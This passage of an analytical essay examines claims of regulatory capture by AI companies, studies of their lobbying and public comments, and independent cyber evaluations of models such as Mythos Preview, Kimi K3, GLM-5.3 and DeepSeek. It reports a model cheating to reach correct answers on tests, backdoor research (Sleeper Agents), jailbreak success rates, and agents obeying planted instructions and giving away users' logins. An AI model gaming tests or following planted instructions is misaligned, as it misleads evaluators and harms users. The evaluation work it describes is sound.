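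### Documented lobbying and anonymous claims

The most damaging claim about the closed laboratories comes from an anonymous source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading laboratories "or their allies" approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. Uren repeated the claim four days later but credited Axios, so there is still only one source. The source did not name a laboratory or a meeting, and "allies" could cover investors, think tanks or former employees.

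Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic. The denial and the source's account could both be true, because OpenAI or an ally of either company might have made the approaches. The source's claim is as hard to check as the security warnings it is meant to discredit. Federal lobbying reports would not settle it, since they list the subjects a company raised and roughly what it spent, but not what its lobbyists said.

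In 2025, OpenAI asked in writing for limits on some Chinese models abroad. In 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open models were "not an argument against openness". In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state sue companies that broke the rules, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. If the two companies had been conspiring against open models, they would probably have endorsed the same bill.

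Forlini reports that Brockman gave $26 million to a political group supporting President Trump, which made him one of the president's top donors in January 2026. The gift may have helped OpenAI gain access, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the company asked for.

### From the leaked bill to the November chip rule

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

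The draft is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than any of its public statements, but not of why. The simple capture theory predicts a strict licensing system that only rich companies can afford, and the bill did not propose one. It fits better with the opposite suspicion, that Anthropic spoke of grave danger in public and asked for mild rules in private. In June, Amodei had proposed that the government could block models with "unacceptable risks", a much lower bar than an imminent catastrophe. Anthropic also had an honest reason to want a judge involved, since it had lost its best model to an unexplained letter. The Commerce Department could hardly have used Amazon's jailbreak to meet the bill's standard.

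The threatened action against Chinese laboratories had not come by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had put no Chinese model developer on the Entity List over distillation and had issued no broad policy on the practice. The government relied mostly on limiting its own purchases. To defend against distillation, Anthropic restricted users' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation, because such edits had helped users extract the model's reasoning. Stout had recommended this kind of remedy in July.

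Amodei's request for mandatory tests made less progress. In late July the administration was close to finishing a process for developers to submit their most advanced models before release, but it was also voluntary. By early December, Congress had still not made testing mandatory. A voluntary system mostly influences companies that want to stay on good terms with Washington. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6, while Moonshot launched K3 without a review.

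The government went furthest on chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for data centres that use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil. American-owned buyers there can qualify for an exception. A rule like this would cover the route through Thailand that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using. It can also limit the training of future models, but it doesn't affect weights people have already downloaded.

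The rule resembles Amodei's request to keep chips from China and works against Nvidia's interest in selling more of them, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's lobbying produced it. The Commerce Department cited the risk that chips would end up in China, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive.

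## Studies of what companies tell policymakers

A single episode like the November chip rule is weak evidence of company influence, because a rule that suits one company may have other causes. Some researchers have instead collected many company statements and classified the arguments or counted the evidence in them. They mostly found companies arguing against regulation, which is some evidence against the idea that the industry relies mainly on fear of AI.

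### What experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers, but nobody then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, where companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important channel of influence. They named lobbying and other direct contact in 13, influence over academics in 10, and withholding or selecting information in 9. The interviewers had shown them a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of the answers.

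Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews covered companies using AI policy against competitors. One expert thought AI developers had no reason to do so yet, because they had not turned their models into successful products. Another thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run could cost a billion dollars. Both reasons are weaker now than at the time of the interviews, a year before DeepSeek released R1. A former congressional staffer described something close to raising rivals' costs, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that competitors must pay to match them.

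Most of the experts also didn't think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public, which is close to Carpenter's standard.

Dean Ball, who later wrote the post about Kimi K3, said in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the technology industry had been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. He thought large technology companies had more often turned existing rules to their advantage. Dickinson worries more about public alarm. He thinks frightened lawmakers act in haste and, because they know little about the technology, rely on the dominant companies to explain it.

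### Arguments in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms by which companies might capture regulation, from lobbying and donations to sponsoring conferences, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They drew 25 of the articles from a pool they had collected themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

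Birhane and colleagues also found that 49 of the articles contained arguments that served to justify the industry's conduct. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in "the AI race". They sorted the arguments into 11 kinds, none of which is a claim that AI itself is dangerous.

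None of the 11 arguments relies on making people afraid of AI itself, though we would expect at least one to if that were the industry's main tool. The national interest argument comes closest, but it appeals to fear of another country's progress and is usually used to call for fewer rules at home, so a company can use fear to argue against regulation as easily as for it.

The study was poorly suited to detecting security scare narratives, though. Its 27 mechanisms include playing down risks and hyping the technology, but not exaggerating the danger of a rival's product. The people who classified the articles could record any argument they noticed but were mainly looking for resistance to regulation. The articles also end in early 2025, before the fights over Kimi K3 and the June export order.

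The choice of articles made a large difference to the results:

| Share of articles containing | 25 from the researchers' own pool | 75 from Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% |
| Competitiveness | 24% | 8% |

The researchers selected articles about capture for their pool, so the Reuters column is a better guide to ordinary news. But lobbying is mostly private, and the 3% measures only how often Reuters reported it.

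Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they recorded exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. In 35 articles, they recorded none in common. They then discussed every disagreement, and the total of 249 includes only the labels they agreed on. In two cases involving copyright and privacy law, both readers recorded that a company had disregarded the law, although the company maintained that it had complied.

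Birhane and colleagues call the industry's influence an emergency, but state that their results don't show whether any of these mechanisms changed a regulation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* quotes them as saying they "cannot draw a causal relationship" between attempts at capture and citizens losing their influence.

### Evidence in public comments

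Companies also write to regulators directly. When an American federal agency plans a rule or wants information, it usually invites written comments and publishes them in a file called a docket. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how companies might abuse this process through "information capture", submitting so much technical material that only they can master it.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 AI dockets from ten agencies. They began with 13,698 comments and removed very short ones, mass-produced letters and a few other kinds, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. It was reasonably but not perfectly accurate when they checked it against comments they had marked by hand.

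The comparison held comment length equal, because longer comments cite more sources, and allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources.

| Commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
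| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, and trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Companies may be leaving the legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

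Tran and colleagues found that comments from businesses contained less technical evidence than comments from universities, the opposite of what we would expect if businesses were overwhelming agencies with it. They therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through an advantage in information. Information overload also came up in only one of Wei and colleagues' interviews.

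However, the comparison at equal length leaves out part of what Wagner feared. Businesses submitted 709 comments, more than any other group, and a regulator has to read all of them. The researchers also left out appendices and other attachments, where a company might put its technical material. And a company can describe its own systems at length without citing anyone, which may be the information that nobody else can check.

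They also looked at how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Businesses did so in 15.6% of their citations to research, compared with 40.3% for universities, although a sentence in the paper's discussion wrongly describes businesses as doing so most often. But when businesses cited their own research, 64.1% of it was preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 48.6% for civil society organisations and 38.5% for universities.

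The 64.1% figure is 75 citations out of 117, and Tran and colleagues present it only as a pattern worth further study. AI researchers of every kind publish preprints, which made up 41.9% of all the research cited in the comments. After allowing for comment length and differences between organisations, the researchers found that no type of commenter relied on preprints significantly more than another. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citation, and only ten of them were businesses.

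Tran and colleagues summarise a 2017 study in which Hemmerich, Klein and Berman examined comments on the Food and Drug Administration's tobacco rules. Opponents of the rules relied more than supporters on sources that had not been peer reviewed or had conflicts of interest. The AI study found no such clear split, but it grouped commenters by type of organisation, not by whether they supported a rule. A company that wanted strict rules and one that wanted none both counted as business, so the results could hide a division like the one over tobacco.

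Tran and colleagues suggest that companies that call for "evidence-based" policy while citing little evidence may be trying to delay regulation. Citation counts can't establish that motive, since a company reporting its own experience may also cite little. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine what each citation was for or whether it influenced anyone.

### What a word count measures

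A June 2026 Financial Times analysis covered official statements, social media posts and articles by Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives. According to Ars Technica, five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic that year related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI.

The gap is large enough that Anthropic almost certainly raises these subjects more often. But the count doesn't distinguish support for restrictions from opposition to them, so a company that spent the year denouncing regulation could score as high as one that spent it asking for regulation. It also doesn't separate warnings about a company's own models, which made up most of Anthropic's warnings in 2026, from warnings about rivals' models.

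The rate also doesn't reflect how strong a warning is. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation in June 2026 with the power to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Few companies have ever asked for stronger oversight. Suppose OpenAI had published 500,000 words by then, 300 of them about risk, a rate of 0.6 per 1,000. A 1,000-word proposal with 30 words about risk would raise the rate only to 0.66.

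A company's rate of warnings also depends on how much other text it publishes. A company that posts a lot about new products and customers will have a low rate even if it warns as often as its competitor.

### Overstating the harm of rules

Companies that practise strategic reassurance, or playing down a danger to avoid rules, often exaggerate what the rules would do. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said that the company had no plans to leave. The Act became law in 2024, and OpenAI still operates in Europe. That doesn't prove his complaint was baseless, because the final Act differed from the draft he was criticising, but he withdrew the threat long before the text was final.

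Abiri (2025) cites Altman's threat in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's March 2025 proposal to the White House, which described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI used this fear to ask for relief from American state laws, and in the same proposal it asked for limits on Chinese models. The proposal therefore combined a warning about a rival with reassurance about OpenAI's own products.

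Abiri thinks such arguments are false as well as self-serving. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, so any lead a country gained by dropping its rules would soon disappear. His evidence that rules cost little is weaker, because much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, such as rules on car exhausts, and may not be a good guide to the cost of testing an AI model. He also advocates regulation and selects examples that support it.

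Companies can also use the language of safety to put off binding rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe how this works with evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out what a model can do. Companies present the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards when a model reaches some level of ability, but they call the science of testing too "nascent" to support detailed laws. Governments then fund research to improve the tests, companies help pay for it, and the voluntary system continues in the meantime.

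Yew and Judge make a conceptual argument with selected examples, so they don't show how common the practice is. They also don't claim that the tests are useless. If the science is immature, delaying detailed rules may be sensible, whoever benefits. One of their examples is a 2024 letter to California's governor about SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in which Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". The example is weaker than it looks because he concluded in the same letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

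Governments reassure people too. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute and complained that officials had used regulation "under the guise of national security". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes that less than a year later the government assigned the same body to review new models before release. Techdirt criticised investors who had warned that President Biden would shut down powerful models and then cheered when President Trump restricted Anthropic's. The officials may have changed their minds in good faith, since Mythos Preview had given them a good reason to reconsider. The investors' reversal is harder to explain that way, because they had objected to the kind of power that Trump used.

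### Checking the claims about SB 1047

The fight over SB 1047 in 2024 offers a better test, because anyone can compare what opponents said with the text of the bill. The bill required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train, and to versions of those models whose further training cost more than $10 million.

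| Claim by opponents | What the bill provided |
|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse (a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator) | An early version made developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which requires a deliberate lie. Later amendments removed this. |
| A required "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI (the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li) | After a June amendment, developers had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. |
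| Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California (OpenAI) | The duties did not depend on where a company had its headquarters. |
| The bill would discourage open models (the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM) | Developers remained responsible for modified versions of their models unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on the changes. |

The claim about jail was wrong, and Li's fear about the kill switch was out of date when she published it that August. OpenAI's prediction was about what people would do, so it can't be disproved from the bill's text, but the bill would still have applied to a company that moved to Texas if it did business in California.

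The AI Alliance had a stronger case. The bill would have required the developer of a large open-weight model to take reasonable care over versions that strangers had modified, a duty that would have been much lighter for a closed laboratory. The Alliance asked for exceptions for open-source models throughout the bill. Yew and Judge treat this as an attempt to escape regulation, and it may have been, but the bill would have placed a real burden on open models.

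Opponents often said that the bill would hurt start-ups, although hardly any start-up could spend $100 million on training one model. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes the bill as a narrow measure that much of the industry fought hard. The institute is a critic of the industry, but the bill's thresholds support calling it narrow. Start-ups that build on other companies' open models could still have been hurt if those companies had stopped publishing them.

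Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised it for covering only the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Many of the bill's opponents in the industry had instead called it too broad. Because the bill never took effect, nobody can measure what it would have cost.

Supporters of the bill also had interests. Dan Hendrycks ran a safety non-profit whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, and he had helped found Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from it. He gave up his stake in July 2024 after critics pointed this out, which is better evidence of his sincerity than a statement would have been.

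### From arguments to motives

Checking claims about SB 1047 required reading the bill, but the studies that count arguments and citations didn't compare what companies said with the rules they were discussing. Their counts therefore don't show whether a claim that appears in 16 articles is true. Researchers can also get closer to motive by comparing what a company tells different audiences. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies support AI regulation in public but much less in private. In the best documented case, Time magazine published a paper in June 2023 that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before. The paper argued that GPT-3 was not by itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict duties under the planned AI Act. A month before Time's report, Altman had asked the US Senate to license powerful models.

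Even this doesn't prove that Altman was insincere, since someone can honestly think that GPT-3 is fairly harmless and that its successors might not be. Finding out whether he was right about either requires testing the models.

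## Independent tests of AI security warnings

A claim can only be tested if it is specific enough to be proved wrong. "Chinese models are a security risk" is too vague to test because it omits what the models are riskier than, who is in danger, and how the harm would happen. Testers have to fill in those gaps first, and their choices can affect the result.

### More dangerous than what

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a procedure for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to existing threats. An analyst names the threat, works out how much of it already exists and how good the current defences are, and only then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps.

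How capable Kimi K3 looks depends on which models it is compared with. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average. The best American models reached 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model before K3, reached 11.

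K3 therefore looks weak beside the best closed models, but it is clearly better than anything people could already download. GLM-5.2 is the better comparison for judging how much K3 would help a criminal, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public can't buy them in that state. A bank that wants a model to summarise loan files should compare K3 with the closed model it would otherwise buy. It cares more about whether K3 would leak the files than about how well K3 can attack networks.

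If regulators assess marginal risk by comparing each open model only with the last one, danger could build up through releases that each add too little to justify blocking them. Comparing models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could download at the start of 2026, would show the total increase. The fixed baseline is better for deciding how much defenders need to prepare, although comparison with the last model is better for deciding whether a particular release should go ahead.

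### What "security risk" can mean

People who call a model a security risk may mean several things, and some of those claims stop being true when users run the model on their own machines.

| Claim | Does it apply to a model on the user's own machines? | Can a test settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| It sends data to a foreign host | No | Yes, by watching the network traffic |
| It contains a hidden backdoor | Yes | A test can find one but can't rule one out |
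| It obeys instructions that strangers plant in documents or web pages | Yes | Largely, for known kinds of attack |
| It helps its own user do harm | Yes, and the user can remove its safeguards | Yes, if testers also measure it without safeguards |
| Nobody can recall it if people misuse it | Yes | No test is needed, but the likely amount of misuse is harder to measure |

*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article that favours restrictions on Chinese models, accepts that no data flows to China when a company runs their weights on American hardware.

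Claims that a model contains a backdoor are the hardest to test, because the model might behave normally until it meets a particular phrase. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possible five-word phrases, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The researchers built the backdoor themselves, so the experiment shows only that a developer could hide one.

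The closest anyone has come to finding something similar in a released Chinese model is a result from the security company CrowdStrike. Just Security reports that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when prompts touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This could be sabotage, but a side effect of political training seems more likely, because a saboteur would have little reason to pick a trigger that so few American programmers would use. Either way, a company can reduce the danger by checking the code and limiting what the model can access. The same precautions apply to a closed model, whose weights the buyer can't inspect.

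The term "weak safeguards" covers two problems. A model may follow a stranger's hidden instructions, which endangers the company using it. It may also help its user plan a crime, which endangers everyone else but does not harm an honest company that uses it. The second problem is a poor reason for buyers to switch, though it may be a good reason for a government to act.

### The Mythos warning

Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was unusually specific. On 7 April 2026 it announced that the model had, largely on its own, found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic also said the model could build working attacks on these flaws. It therefore gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing,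 so that they could fix their software first. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

AISI tested the model that month with two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, the model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The harder exercise was the 32-step network attack that K3 later attempted, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

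The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to solve a second simulation, of industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version solved the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

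AISI had no product to sell, so its result is the best evidence that the warning was accurate about the model's abilities. AISI didn't test whether only Mythos had those abilities, but Stanislav Fort's company, AISLE, tried to. AISLE sells a system that finds and fixes software flaws, so it has a reason to argue that customers don't need Mythos.

Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully, and another declared the code secure.

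Fort acknowledges the limits of the comparison. He gave the models the right piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to find it among many thousands. The models could not run programs or try again after a mistake. After publication, a reader pointed out that one model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code, so Fort retested. Of the six models that he ran three times on the corrected code, only one was right every time, and three were wrong every time.

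Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, and a model catches all five but also flags a tenth of the sound ones. Its users get about 1,000 false reports along with the five real ones. The false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower than in Fort's retest, because corrected code closely resembles the flawed original, but even a low rate would overwhelm the maintainers of a large program.

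*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the dispute, lists well-known commentators who cited Fort's experiment as evidence that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated Mythos's abilities. Fort himself wrote that Mythos was almost certainly capable "to an outstanding degree" but objected to the suggestion that its abilities were exclusive. He later gave stronger evidence in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which reports that AISLE's full system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it, and that FreeBSD's security team confirmed them, so finding flaws did not require Mythos. Fort's experiments do not show whether the cheaper models could have built attacks unaided, which was what Anthropic feared most.

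Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". The limited release brought Anthropic a lot of attention, but AISI's results make it hard to argue that the fear was baseless. OpenAI has since adopted much the same policy. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that both companies require organisations to register before using the models most capable of attacks. Altman may still have been right about Anthropic's motives, which tests of the model cannot reveal.

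### The spread of similar models

Anthropic also predicted that other developers would soon have similar models. On 14 August, Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai warned about its own model and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai released them at the end of the month, less than five months after the Mythos announcement.

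Z.ai gained something by advertising the model's skill, but several testers with other interests agreed that it was strong.

- CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).
- Irregular, a private testing firm, found that it could complete multi-stage attacks. In separate tests it broke its instructions to reach correct answers, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports, so some benchmark scores may flatter it.

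In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, producing 50 working attacks in 410 attempts against Mythos Preview's 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That difference is well within chance. But Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 was still ahead. Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, show GLM-5.3 scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attack development, and Mythos 5 scoring 78.0%.

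Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison. The comparison also matters less than the report's claim about the model's abilities, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, however good they are. That claim has outside support.

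GLM-5.3's real-world effects are less clear. On 6 October, Nathan Lambert, the open-model developer who writes Interconnects, pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it after more than a month. Blanco adds that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does, but only slightly, because attackers rarely announce which software they used, and five weeks is a short time to plan, carry out and investigate a major break-in.

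General statistics on software flaws could mislead here too. If AI doubled the number of known flaws and attackers kept exploiting 1% of them, the exploitation rate would stay the same even though attackers were exploiting twice as many flaws.

Anthropic said it limited the release of Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, but these discoveries protect users only once maintainers fix the flaws.

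A security fix protects users only once they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report from the research group in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

### The GPT-2 precedent

Seven years earlier, OpenAI had faced a charge like Altman's. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company released larger versions in stages, and in August two recent graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

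GPT-2 was too weak to do what OpenAI feared. Machine-written spam and fake articles did become common, but with much better models, so the warning was more premature than baseless. It was also hard to check, because the danger depended on how readers and criminals would react and no outside body tested the model before the announcement. Anthropic's claims about Mythos were easier to check because they concerned specific flaws in specific programs, which software maintainers could confirm.

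The GPT-2 episode is therefore weak evidence against later warnings from AI laboratories. It shows that withholding a model for a few months does only modest harm when the fear turns out to be wrong. It also shows that withholding works only briefly, since two graduates caught up in six months.

### Official tests of Chinese models

CAISI's evaluations have shaped the American debate about Chinese models more than any other evaluations. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as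 likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by a stranger. In a simulated office, for example, they gave away their users' login details.

These are specific results about a real weakness. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the results apply to companies that host the model. They therefore don't show what happens to data in DeepSeek's app. A buyer would also want to know the baseline rate, because 12 times 1% and 12 times 5% call for very different precautions.

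Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the tests showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", but they covered only one Chinese company, and foreign AI also includes French and Canadian models. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, correctly objects that the evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft, though a reader of Lutnick's statement could easily assume it does. Hartford publishes open models himself, and his objection doesn't affect the result about planted instructions.

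CAISI's later reports were less favorable to American models. In 2025, CAISI had found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

The V4 report also explains how CAISI combines many tests into one score. It borrows a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student with an ability and each task as a question with a difficulty:

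chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales them so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With that 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4's odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 would solve half the time. CAISI estimated that V4 was eight months behind the American frontier.

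DeepSeek's own benchmarks had put it only two months behind, but Chinese developers choose favourable tests too. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that were not public, which developers were less likely to have trained on. This makes CAISI's estimate more credible than DeepSeek's.

In its December 2025 report on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek's V3.1. It also found that the model's answers matched Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese but 7% in English, so a warning about propaganda applies more to buyers whose customers speak Chinese.

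The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and in the middle of the policy dispute about it. K3 gained control of the target, the most serious outcome, in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers called the results preliminary, and K3's overall cybersecurity score came from ExploitBench alone.

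The test supported a moderate view. K3 was well short of the frontier but better than any earlier open model, and it did whatever the testers asked. The test did not look for backdoors, the danger Dean Ball had expected officials to stress.

### Whether the tester is independent

CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win. It lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Foreign audiences may doubt its warnings, as foreign patients would doubt a drug regulator with a duty to promote domestic medicines.

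The government also controls what CAISI publishes. A former State Department official writing in Just Security saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office (2026) responded to the story with a letter of concern. CAISI did publish assessments of three Chinese models, GLM-5.2, K3 and GLM-5.3, between July and September. A tester that publishes only on foreign models can mislead buyers even if all its numbers are accurate.

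Its leadership has also been unstable. In April the administration dropped its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher as director (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Chris Fall, whom it chose instead, resigned in July.

The results themselves are more reassuring. CAISI reported that V4 was cheap and that GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to planted instructions and jailbreaking than other Chinese open models. A tester that only wanted to frighten buyers would have left those findings out. A government competing in AI also has conflicting reasons to distort its results. It may want Chinese models to look weak, so that nobody buys them, or dangerous, so that restrictions seem justified, and evidence for one tends to undermine the other.

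Joint tests partly address the conflict of interest, since a British institute has less reason than an American one to protect American companies' sales. Just Security, which supports more joint testing, argues that such tests would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions as protectionism. They would also make it harder for Washington to impose restrictions that the results don't support.

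### How far behind open models are

Several groups have estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. This lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
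| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
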